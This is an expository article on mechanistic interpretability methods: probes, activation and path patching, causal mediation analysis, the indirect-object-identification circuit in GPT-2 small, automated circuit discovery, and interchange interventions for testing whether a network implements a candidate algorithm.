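# Causal abstraction and activation patching as tests for mediating internal variables

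## What it means to test for an internal variable

Causal abstraction and activation patching are methods for finding out how a neural network arrives at its outputs. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithm a trained network carries out from the numbers inside it. A researcher starts with a guess about an intermediate result, for example that a network checks whether two words agree in number before it picks a verb. The researcher changes the part of the network's internal state that supposedly holds this result, lets the computation run on, and compares the new output with the one the guess implies. Passing the test doesn't prove the guess correct, because several incompatible guesses can pass the same test.

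Such tests are necessary because different processes can produce the same behaviour. If one person calculates the square root of 1,764 and another finds it in a printed table, both answer 42. The printed table is a lookup table, which stores an output for every input and retrieves it without computing anything in between. Training adjusts a neural network until its outputs are right, and either process can produce right outputs.

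### A machine that only retrieves

The classic argument for caring about the difference comes from the philosopher Ned Block. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he described a machine that can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types but, Block argued, has no intelligence. He was arguing against a view he drew from the Turing test, that intelligence is simply the capacity to give such replies. In the test, a human judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

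The construction starts from the fact that a person can type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour. A vast team of programmers goes through them all and records on tape every string that reads as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. When the judge types a sentence, A, the machine searches the tape for strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine searches for strings that begin with A, B and C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. In a variant, the programmers arrange the material as a tree, with one reply for each possible opening, one for each possible response to that reply, and so on.

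Every reply the machine gives is sensible, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it prints a clever pun, some programmer thought of the pun. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing behind it, a view he named psychologism. The processing doesn't have to resemble a human's. Block would count Martians as intelligent if they behaved as people do but had quite different psychological mechanisms. He denied only that certain kinds of process, such as retrieval from a list, could amount to intelligence.

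Nobody could build the table-lookup machine. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) estimated that a tree for an hour's conversation would need about 10^17,500 nodes, even with a cap on message length and a restricted vocabulary. This does little to weaken a thought experiment about what the concept of intelligence includes. McDermott's main objection was that if cognitive science one day produces a program that models a human mind, an automatic procedure could convert it into an equivalent table, much as a compiler speeds up code by working out results in advance. No team of witty programmers would be involved. Anyone who credits the original program with mental states should then, he argued, credit the table with them too. Ben-Yami objected in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) that if the machine lacks intelligence, the evidence for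 this is in its linguistic behaviour, not its processing.

These objections bear on whether the machine is intelligent. Either way, a system that retrieves answers differs internally from one that computes them, and an experimenter can look for the difference. The question arises in practice with neural networks. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point to experiments in which deep networks memorised huge sets of randomly labelled examples, which had no rule to learn. They suggest treating "Blockhead", as philosophers now call Block's machine, as the null hypothesis about language models, to be kept until evidence refutes it.

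### Three demands on an internal variable

Block said only that his machine lacks a "richness" of information processing, and he admitted that he wished he could say more. Earlier in the paper, though, he mentioned a plausible view that intelligence consists in having beliefs, desires and other mental states that change in certain ways in response to one another and to the senses.

That view belongs to functionalism, the theory that a mental state's causal role makes it the type of state it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simplified account of pain, in which bodily injury tends to cause pain, and pain tends to cause a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire for the pain to stop, anxiety, and wincing if no stronger desire prevents it. Most of these effects are other mental states, which behaviourism left out. As Block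 explained in *Troubles with Functionalism*, behaviourists identify a mental state with a disposition to act in certain ways given certain inputs, whereas functionalists include other mental states among both the conditions and the results. A system therefore has the states that a functionalist theory describes only if it contains states that interact as the theory specifies.

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson (2007), in *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, used this idea to explain what is wrong with Blockhead. Their version controls a whole body. It contains a tree of every stimulus that could reach a man, Jones, over 150 years, with the response Jones would make to each. At any moment one node of the tree is active. The next stimulus selects a response from that node and determines which node becomes active next, but the responses in every node were fixed from the start. They compare this to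 a recipe for roast duck that refers the cook to another recipe for the sauce. The duck recipe affects whether the cook reads the sauce recipe, but not what the sauce recipe contains. In a thinker, by contrast, the content of a thought depends on the contents of earlier thoughts.

What is missing from Blockhead on this account is quite narrow. It does have an internal state that varies with its history, namely which node is active. If someone reached in and activated a different node, its later responses would change. So a state can track something and make a difference to behaviour in a system that does nothing but retrieve. The diagnosis suggests three demands on any claim that a system uses an internal variable:

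1. Encoding: some identifiable state of the system carries the variable, so that an observer could recover the variable's value from it.
2. Effect: changing that state changes what follows, in the way that a change in the variable should.
3. Interaction: the effect runs through other internal states or depends on them.

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson, whose philosophy is behind these demands, had in mind thoughts that shape later thoughts over minutes or years. Interpretability researchers mostly study steps within a single computation, which may last a fraction of a second. A pocket calculator meets all three demands when it carries a digit from one column to the next, since the carried digit affects the answer by combining with the digits already there. The demands therefore separate computing from retrieving, but they don't separate thinkers from everything else.

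### Causal models, interventions and mediators

Testing the demands requires a precise way to write down what depends on what. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses causal models for this. A causal model is a pair M = (V, F). V is a set of variables, each with its own range of possible values. F contains one mechanism for each variable, a function that determines the variable's value from the values of other variables, called its parents. Variables without parents have constant values. If the dependencies contain no loops, we can run the model by starting with the variables that have no parents and working forward.

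Their example is a small circuit for a task known as hierarchical equality. The input consists of two pairs, and the question is whether the pairs show the same relation. Two squares followed by two circles get the answer yes, because both pairs match. So do a square and a circle followed by a circle and a square, because neither pair matches. Two squares followed by a square and a circle get the answer no. With inputs that can only be 0 or 1, the circuit looks like this:

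```
A1      A2        A3      A4
  \    /            \    /
    B1                B2
      \              /
        \          /
             C
```

B1, B2 and C are XNOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs match and 0 when they differ. B1 compares A1 with A2, B2 compares A3 with A4, and C compares B1 with B2. On the input 0, 0, 1, 0, the first pair matches, so B1 is 1. The second pair differs, so B2 is 0. B1 and B2 differ, so C is 0.

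An intervention fixes a variable to a chosen value, overriding its usual mechanism, and lets the rest of the model run. If we set B2 to 1 on the same input, A3 and A4 are still 1 and 0, but B2 no longer depends on them, and C compares 1 with 1 and outputs 1. If we instead observed a case in which B2 happened to be 1, A3 and A4 would match as well, and we could not tell whether C was responding to B2 or directly to the inputs.

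Investigators applied the same reasoning to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, as Grzankowski (2024) recounts in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*. Hans reliably tapped out correct answers. The investigators varied who was present, whether he wore blinders and whether the questioner knew the answer. They found that his success depended on the questioner's knowledge and that he was reacting to unintended cues from the people around him.

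A mediator is an internal variable through which an input affects an output. In the circuit, B2 mediates the whole effect of A3 on C, so changing A3 while holding B2 fixed does not change C. In larger systems, a variable often mediates only part of an input's effect, and statisticians have developed mediation analysis to separate that part from the rest.

B1 also illustrates the interaction requirement, because its effect on the output C depends on B2. When B2 is 1, changing B1 from 0 to 1 raises C from 0 to 1, but when B2 is 0, the same change lowers C from 1 to 0.

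A researcher has to look inside the circuit to see any of this, because other systems can produce the same outputs. When the inputs are 0s and 1s, C is 1 exactly when the number of 1s is even. A circuit that paired A1 with A3 and A2 with A4 would therefore give the same output for all sixteen input combinations, as would a device that counted the 1s or a table of sixteen stored answers. If each input could take three or more values, the regrouped circuit would give the wrong output for some combinations, but a large enough table never would.

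### The parts of a neural network

A neural network consists of many simple arithmetic units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, which are set during training, then adds the results and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. Each layer takes the activations of earlier layers as its input. Activations change with the network's input, while the weights stay the same.

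Even in a small network, one variable of the circuit can correspond to a group of units. Geiger and colleagues built such a network by hand for the hierarchical equality task. In its first layer, two units handle the first pair of inputs, x1 and x2. One computes x1 − x2 and the other x2 − x1, and each replaces a negative result with zero. Both activations are zero if the inputs are equal, and exactly one is positive if they differ. Both are needed to determine B1, which represents whether x1 equals x2, because a zero from one unit could mean either that the inputs are equal or that they differ in the direction the other unit detects.

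Language models use a larger design, the transformer. It first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Millière and Buckner note, for example, that GPT-4 breaks "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". Each token gets a vector, a long list of numbers, which a series of layers then modifies. Within a layer, components called attention heads bring in information from other tokens, with weights that depend on the context. When the model processes the word "it", for instance, a head can bring in information from the noun that "it" refers to. A block of ordinary units then processes each token's vector separately. The heads and blocks add their results to the vector rather than replacing it, and this running total is called the residual stream. Later layers receive the total, so an attention head's contribution can reach the output directly or through heads in later layers.

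A network of this kind is already a causal model. Every activation is a variable, and the formula that produces it is its mechanism. A researcher intervenes by pausing the computation, overwriting some activations and resuming it. Neuroscientists have no comparable access to a brain. Geiger and colleagues observe that interventions on artificial networks are limited only by the computation they require.

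### What a probe leaves open

The simplest way to look for a variable in a network is to train a probe, a classifier that predicts the variable's value from the network's activations. A researcher runs the network on many inputs without intervening on it, records the activations at some layer, labels each record with the variable's true value, and trains the probe on the labeled records. If the probe does well on inputs that it did not see in training, the activations contain information about the variable. For the hand-built network, a probe that checked whether the first two activations were both zero would recover B1 without error.

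A probe can therefore meet the encoding demand, but a sufficiently flexible classifier may compute the variable itself. Given the raw inputs A1 and A2, it can learn to report whether they match, even though the network has not computed anything yet. A linear probe cannot do this with two raw bits, because it only takes a weighted sum and applies a cut-off. This is one reason researchers often use only linear probes.

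No probe can show that a state meets the effect demand. Suppose someone adds two units to the hand-built network, with the same incoming weights as the pair that carries B1 but outgoing weights of zero. A probe would read B1 from the new units as accurately as from the old ones, but overwriting the new units would not change the output. Grzankowski makes the general point that an internal state can correlate reliably with a feature while the correlation is irrelevant to anything that goes on in the system. Following the philosopher Fred Dretske, he holds that a state represents a feature only if the system uses the state because it indicates that feature.

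Adding probes also does not show whether the two variables interact. Probes for B1 and B2 could both succeed on units that never influence each other, or that influence nothing at all. To show that the network compares the two values, a researcher has to set them independently, in all four combinations, and check that the output is 1 when they match and 0 when they differ.

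## Swapping internal states: activation patching and path patching

A researcher can intervene on B2 in the XNOR circuit by setting it to 0 or 1. But in a language model, the output of an attention head is a list of numbers, and nobody knows in advance which list would mean "these two match". In activation patching, the researcher avoids this problem by running the model on a second input, copying the head's output from that run and pasting it into the run under study.

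### Replacing one internal state

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced indirect object identification (IOI), a task that researchers still use to try out such methods. A model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that isn't the subject of the last clause. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model OpenAI released in 2019, preferred the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

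To find out whether a particular attention head contributes to this, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Choose two inputs that differ in the fact of interest. The source input is the sentence above, with the answer "Mary". The base input is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", with the answer "John".
2. Run the model on the source input and record the head's output.
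3. Run the model on the base input and record its answer.
4. Run the base input again, overwrite the head's output with the recorded one, and let all later layers recompute.
5. Compare the answers from steps 3 and 4.

A patch usually moves the output only part of the way from "John" to "Mary". Repeating steps 4 and 5 for every head shows which heads matter. The same procedure works for a single unit, or for the whole residual stream at one token and layer.

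The two sentences share almost everything. Both are in English, involve two people and a gift, and repeat a name. A head that tracks only these shared facts has much the same output in both runs, so patching it changes little. Ablation, an older method, overwrites the head's activation with zeros, which removes everything the head contributes, including information about the shared facts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, therefore recommend patching over ablation in most situations.

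### Scoring the change

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Researchers mostly measure the effect of a patch in one of these ways:

- Probability: P(Mary) after the patch minus P(Mary) before it.
- Logit difference: LD = logit(Mary) − logit(John). Researchers often rescale the change to (LD patched − LD base) / (LD source − LD base), so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it fully restored the source answer.
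- KL divergence: D = Σ P(t) log(P(t) / Q(t)), summed over all tokens t. P is the distribution of outputs in the source run, and Q is the distribution in the run under comparison. D is zero when the two agree, and the score is the amount by which the patch reduces D.

The choice of metric can determine whether patching detects a component. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched each head of GPT-2 small on IOI sentences and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. Two heads in this model push against the right name. The probability of that name averaged only 0.03 in the base run, so patching could lower it by at most 0.03 on average. One of the two heads lowered it by 0.022 and went undetected because the cut-off was 0.027. Zhang and Nanda detected both heads when they used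 logit difference as the metric.

Probability also exaggerates some effects. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They trust logit difference most. It is unaffected by a head that raises every name's logit equally, which is usually what the researcher wants. But the base run strongly favours "John", so a patch that merely damages the model can reduce that preference and look like progress towards "Mary". KL divergence would expose such damage because it covers the whole output, but it also picks up changes unrelated to either name.

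### Direct and indirect effects

Activation patching applies causal mediation analysis. The standard illustration, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a drug that treats a disease but gives patients a headache. They take aspirin for the headache, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug therefore affects the disease both directly and indirectly, through the aspirin, which is the mediator.

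Let x be 1 if the patient takes the drug and 0 if not. Z(x) is the amount of aspirin the patient then takes, and Y(x, z) is the outcome with treatment x and aspirin z. Three differences matter:

- Total effect: TE = Y(1, Z(1)) − Y(0, Z(0))
- Natural direct effect: NDE = Y(1, Z(0)) − Y(0, Z(0))
- Natural indirect effect: NIE = Y(0, Z(1)) − Y(0, Z(0))

The direct effect is the change in outcome when the patient gets the drug but aspirin is held at its no-drug level. The indirect effect is the change when the patient doesn't get the drug but takes as much aspirin as the drug would have led to. A clinic can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug, but a researcher can run a network on any input as often as they like. Activation patching measures the indirect effect in a network, with x = 0 as the base input, x = 1 as the source input and Z as the patched site.

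Suppose Z(x) = x and Y = 1 + 2x + 3z + 4xz, where x is 1 with the treatment and 0 without it. The treatment raises Y from 1 to 10, so the total effect is 9. Changing x alone raises Y from 1 to 3, so the direct effect is 2. Changing z alone raises Y from 1 to 4, so the indirect effect is 3. These sum to 5, which is 4 less than the total, because the term 4xz is nonzero only when x and z are both 1. Direct and indirect effects add up to the total when the mediator's influence does not depend on the rest of the input.

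The discrepancy is more extreme in the XNOR circuit. If neither pair matches in the base input and both match in the source input, the output is 1 for both inputs, so the total effect is zero. But patching B1 alone gives B1 = 1 and B2 = 0, which changes the output to 0. A researcher who looked for mediators only when the two inputs produced different outputs would miss B1.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, brought this framework to language models. Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigned "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They measured effects as proportional changes, so the total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure the indirect effect, they left "nurse" in the sentence but gave selected units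 the activations they have when the word is "man".

They combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts. The average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 small and 0.12 in a copy with random weights. Patching 4% of the trained model's units had as large an effect as patching all of them, and most of those units were in the first hidden layer or in the token vectors that feed it. They tested attention heads on different sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". Patching 10 heads matched the effect of patching all 144, and many of the other 134 reduced the effect.

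*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), a longer version of the study by the same team, compared the effect of patching all the heads at once with the sum of their separate effects. The two differed by at most 11.3%, and for the top heads the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total. The team called this surprising in a network that is far from linear. It means that these heads contributed to the bias mostly independently of one another.

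### Restoring a value or corrupting it

Researchers can patch in either direction between a run on a clean input, where the model behaves as it should, and a run on a corrupted input, where it doesn't. In denoising, they put a clean value into the corrupted run and see whether the behaviour returns. In noising, they put a corrupted value into the clean run and see whether the behaviour breaks. The two methods can give effects of different sizes. In the numerical example above, denoising Z raises Y from 1 to 4, a change of 3, while noising Z lowers it from 10 to 3, a change of 7.

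With logic gates, the two directions can give completely different results. Suppose A and B are both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run, and the output depends only on A and B.

| Run | A | B | A AND B | A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoising A: corrupted run, clean A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Noising A: clean run, corrupted A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

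Either patch leaves one input at 1 and the other at 0. An AND gate then outputs 0, so denoising A does not restore the behaviour and noising A breaks it. An OR gate outputs 1, so denoising A restores the behaviour and noising A does not break it. A researcher who only denoised would wrongly conclude that A is irrelevant in the AND circuit, and one who only noised would make the same mistake about the OR circuit.

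People often say that denoising tests whether a component is sufficient for the behaviour and noising whether it is necessary. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, does so and recommends denoising where components are redundant, as in an OR gate. But a component that is "sufficient" in this sense may still depend on earlier ones. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a later unit combines the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". Denoising that unit alone restores the answer, because its clean value already contains the result of the head's work. Noising reveals the head as well. On their account, denoising needs to restore only a cross-section of the circuit, whereas noising can reveal every part that the behaviour needs.

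### Tracing factual recall

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used denoising to study where a model retrieves facts. GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, should complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They corrupted the input by adding random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens. They then reran the corrupted input many times, each time restoring one internal state to its clean value, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned.

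Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at a single place, layer 15 at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the contributions of the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) alone recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring those of attention alone recovered only 1.6.

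To test how these states affected one another, the team held the MLPs at the subject's last token at their corrupted values, then restored the residual stream below them. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding attention fixed in the same way did not produce this difference. So the early states had acted through the middle-layer MLPs, and Meng and colleagues proposed that these MLPs retrieve stored facts about the subject.

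They supported the proposal by editing the weights of one middle MLP to insert new facts. On a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. But ordinary retraining of a single layer achieved 99.6% on the same measure, and inserting a fact into a layer doesn't show that the model originally stored such facts there.

The location also depended on the method. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the random noise with a swap of subjects, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, the peak in the middle layers shrank to between a half and a fifth of its size. Meng and colleagues had also restored several neighbouring MLPs at once. Patching one layer at a time gave a fairly weak peak, while patching windows of three, five or ten layers gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects, so several layers may work together. The importance of the subject's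 last token varied with the metric. Patches there had 4.33 times as much effect as patches at the subject's middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as much when measured by logit difference. Zhang and Nanda did not call the original result an illusion, but it supports a much less precise location than a map with a single peak would suggest.

### Following one route

Ordinary patching lets the new value affect everything downstream. Suppose changing component A changes the output C, and so does changing component B, which reads from A. A may act on C only through B, or it may act on C directly while B boosts or dampens the signal. Patching A gives the same result in both cases.

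Path patching tells these cases apart by letting the changed value travel along one route only. Wang and colleagues introduced the technique for IOI. To test whether one attention head (the sender) affects the output through another (the receiver), the researcher can do the following:

1. Run the base input and record the output of every attention head.
2. Run the source input and record the sender's output.
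3. Run the base input again with the sender at its source value and every other head held at its base value. The MLPs recompute. Record what now reaches the receiver.
4. Run the base input once more, give the receiver what step 3 recorded, and let everything after the receiver recompute as usual. Score the change in the output.

If the receiver is the model's final output, step 3 already gives the answer. Holding the other heads fixed in that step blocks any influence that passes through them. The MLPs stay free, so an influence that passes from sender to receiver through an MLP still counts as direct. If the MLPs were held fixed too, some of these direct effects would disappear, so whether an effect counts as direct depends on which components the researcher chooses to hold fixed.

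Path patching helps test the requirement that internal states affect one another, which probes and single patches don't test. If changing the sender alters the answer through the receiver, one internal state has acted through another. This doesn't show how that state combines with others. To find that out, the researcher has to vary them independently, as with B1 and B2 in the XNOR circuit.

### The circuit for indirect object identification

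Wang and colleagues worked backwards from GPT-2 small's output. Their base inputs were IOI sentences. To make each source input, they replaced the sentence's two names with three unrelated ones, so that no name was repeated and there was no correct answer. This was noising, so a large fall in the logit difference meant that a path mattered.

They first patched the direct path from each of the model's 144 heads to the output. Patching three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the numbers give the layer and the head, counting from zero), caused a large fall. Patching two others, 10.7 and 11.10, caused a large rise, so those two normally work against the right answer. The three helpful heads directed on average 59% of their attention to the indirect object, "Mary" in the example. The team suspected that these heads copy whatever name they attend to, so it computed what each would write if it attended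 entirely to a given name. The name was among the five tokens that the head's output favoured most in more than 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The team called these heads Name Movers.

Next they asked what makes the Name Movers attend to Mary. An attention head determines where to attend by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position. They used path patching from each earlier head to the Name Movers' queries and found four heads that mattered. These S-Inhibition Heads reduce the Name Movers' attention to the subject, John. They rely in turn on heads that detect that John has already appeared.

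The final circuit contains 26 heads in seven groups. Roughly, it finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. This is much stronger evidence for mediating variables than a map of important heads, because the analysis traces effects from one internal state to the next and assigns each state a role that further experiments could have contradicted.

The circuit is still incomplete. The team tested whether it does the task as well as the whole model, whether it includes every component the model uses, and whether it includes any unused ones. The circuit did better than a simpler alternative but failed the hardest of these tests. Some heads take over only when a researcher disables others, which a later section discusses. The team also did not examine the MLPs closely. Removing any one of them except the first did little harm, but removing all the later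 ones together made the model unable to do the task.

Simpler methods would have missed much of the circuit. Zhang and Nanda detected at most one of the three Name Movers when they patched single heads and corrupted only the second mention of John. When they instead corrupted the first mention of John and the name Mary, they detected all three with almost every variant of the method.

### Automating the search

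Finding the IOI circuit took a lot of manual work. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) automated the search for connections with an algorithm called ACDC. The researcher supplies clean and corrupted inputs, a graph of the model's components and a threshold. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards. At each connection, it substitutes the corrupted value and measures how much this increases the KL divergence from the full model's output distribution. If the increase is below the threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the connection.

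One test used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. But on two tiny transformers built to carry out known algorithms, it performed poorly when it patched in activations from corrupted inputs, though it recovered the circuits perfectly when it patched in zeros. Its success also depended on the score and, in one case, on the order in which it examined the connections. ACDC automates the search, but the researcher still has to choose the inputs, the score and the graph, and these choices affect which circuit it finds.

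### Recent uses

Researchers have since applied patching to other kinds of model. *reward-lens* (2026) is a software library for studying reward models, which score the responses of language models. It treats the response people preferred as the clean input and the one they rejected as the corrupted input. Its documentation recommends denoising to find "which components alone flip the call". The Nobel example is a reason to be wary of "alone", since a late component may flip the verdict only because its clean value includes what earlier components computed.

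IOI has become a benchmark. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the task to study when GPT-2 small fails, and reports that the model gets 79.7% of its prompts right, far below the 99.3% in the original paper. One likely reason is the scoring, since ranking "Mary" above "John" is easier than ranking it above every other token.

The IOI circuit is well known, so an AI agent that "rediscovers" it may be retrieving a memorised answer. This makes IOI a poor test of whether the agent can analyse a network. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which OpenAI's language model GPT-5 describes the Name Movers and the S-Inhibition Heads and refers to published accounts of them. The answer credits the work to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley.

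Standards for judging such claims are also unsettled. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, counts the IOI circuit work among the early studies that extended circuit research to language models. It proposes a common framework for evaluating claims about mechanisms and cites recent calls for reproducible, falsifiable claims in interpretability research.

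### What a positive result supports

If a patch changes the answer, the patched site matters for the difference between these two inputs. If one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks the same about Joe Biden, patching can reveal components that distinguish the two people. It will miss any component that represents only that the answer should be a country, even if the model needs that component to answer.

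Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this dependence on the contrast in *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*. They used sentences such as "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful", where changing "successful" to "available" changes who "he" is. In the language model ALBERT, swapping the state at that word between the two sentences strongly shifted the model's choice of person, at least in the early layers. Swaps between near-synonyms, such as "accessible" and "available", had no significant effect. The word's position still mattered, but these inputs didn't differ in any way that affected the answer.

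A positive result also doesn't show what the site encodes. In the IOI pair at the start of this section, the source sentence repeats "John" and the base sentence repeats "Mary". The sentences also differ in whether the repeated name came second or first, and in whether the answer is "Mary" or "John". A head whose patch restores "Mary" might therefore carry the repeated name, its position or the answer. A different source, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", partly separates these possibilities. Its repeated name comes first, as in the base sentence, so patching a head that carries only the position should have no effect, whereas patching one that carries the repeated name or the answer should still push the output towards "Mary". To go further, the researcher has to specify exactly which variable the head should carry and predict the answer for every swap.

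## Testing a named variable: causal abstraction and interchange interventions

An activation patch shows that a site affects the answer. To find out what the site represents, a researcher can write down an algorithm the network might be carrying out, as a causal model with named intermediate variables, and make the same swap in the algorithm and in the network. This paired swap is called an interchange intervention. The researcher can work out by hand what the algorithm would answer after any swap, then check whether the network gives the same answer.

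Stanford AI Lab explains the idea with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The candidate algorithm computes S = x + y and then adds z. On the base input 1, 3, 5, S is 4 and the output is 9. On the source input 4, 5, 6, S is 9. If we set S to 9 in the base run, the algorithm outputs 9 + 5 = 14. If some part of the network carries S, copying its activations from the source run into the base run should make the network output 14 too.

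A network can add perfectly and still fail this test. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a network with three hidden units that compute x + y, x + y + z and z. The output copies the second unit and ignores the other two. Swapping the first unit therefore leaves the output at 9, even though that unit holds x + y. Swapping the third unit also leaves it at 9, and swapping the second gives 15, so no unit plays the role of S.

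### Matching interventions at two levels

Causal abstraction is the relation that holds when all such interventions have matching effects. Call the network L, for low-level, and the candidate algorithm H, for high-level. H is an abstraction of L if

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that we can translate. L_i is the network under intervention i, and Run gives the values of all variables once the computation has finished. The function ω turns an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm, and τ turns a state of the network into values for the algorithm's variables. There are then two ways to reach a state of the algorithm. We can intervene on the network, let it run and translate the result, or we can translate the intervention and run the algorithm. The equation requires both to end in the same place.

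Paul Rubenstein and colleagues introduced this condition in 2017 as "exact transformation". It puts few limits on τ, which may use the whole state of the network to determine a single variable. In 2019, Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined a stricter relation, constructive abstraction, in which each variable of the algorithm has its own group of units, whose activations determine its value. The groups do not overlap, and some units may belong to no group.

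In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) proved that three steps are enough to describe any such grouping: leaving out the units that stand for nothing, merging each remaining group into one variable, and merging values that the algorithm doesn't distinguish. They show why the last step matters with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. Saying that it pecked because the target was crimson wrongly suggests that it would have ignored a scarlet one.

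Activation patching fits into the same framework. Geiger and colleagues point out that mediation analysis amounts to a candidate algorithm whose variables form a chain from input to mediator to output. A more detailed algorithm makes more specific predictions.

### A network small enough to check by hand

The hand-built network for hierarchical equality, which Geiger and colleagues designed to match the XNOR circuit, is small enough for us to calculate a swap in full. If we write ReLU for the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, the four units of its first layer are:

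- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4) and h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

Let d1 = h1 + h2 and d2 = h3 + h4. These are the sizes of the differences within the two pairs, so with inputs of 0 and 1 each is 0 if the pair matches and 1 if it doesn't. The second layer computes ReLU(d1 − d2), ReLU(d2 − d1), d1 and d2, and the output unit combines the four with weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99:

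y = ReLU(|d1 − d2| − 0.99·d1 − 0.99·d2)

The alignment map assigns h1 and h2 to B1, which is 1 if their activations are equal. It assigns h3 and h4 to B2 in the same way. It assigns y to C, which is 1 if y is 0, meaning that the pairs show the same relation. The map doesn't assign the second layer to any variable.

Take 1, 0, 1, 1 as the base input and 1, 1, 0, 1 as the source, and swap the units for B1.

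| Run | h1, h2 | h3, h4 | y | Network's answer | B1, B2 | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | no | 0, 1 | no |
| Source | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | no | 1, 0 | no |
| Base with h1, h2 from source | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | yes | 1, 1 | yes |

The network and the algorithm agree in all three runs. The third is the interesting one, because neither input has the answer "yes".

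(A copy of the paper that shows the last two weights as +0.99 has lost the minus signs. With +0.99, the network would output 1.98 on the input 1, 0, 0, 1 and answer "no", although both pairs differ and the right answer is "yes".)

The 16 possible bases and 16 possible sources give 256 swaps of B1, and the network and the algorithm agree on all of them. The regrouped circuit gives the same outputs but compares A1 with A3 and A2 with A4. We can test whether h1 and h2 carry its first comparison using base 0, 0, 0, 0 and source 0, 0, 1, 1. The regrouped circuit predicts "no" because the source's first and third inputs differ, but the network outputs "yes" because the source's first two inputs match. The circuit's predictions match the network's outputs in exactly half of the 256 swaps. Interchange interventions can therefore distinguish two algorithms that no test of inputs and outputs could,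 at least for a given alignment map.

This network also shows why researchers copy activations from real runs. Suppose we set h1 and h2 to 5 in the base run. They are equal, so the alignment map gives B1 = 1 and the algorithm outputs "yes". But d1 is now 10, so y is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1 and the network outputs "no". This mismatch is not evidence against the algorithm, because no input makes both units positive. The alignment map should be undefined for such states, and swapping a single group from a real run never produces them.

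### Scoring partial agreement

Trained networks rarely match a simple algorithm on every swap, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Ordinary accuracy is the special case in which the base and the source are the same input, since the swap then changes nothing. A network can therefore have perfect ordinary accuracy and a poor IIA, like the adding network above.

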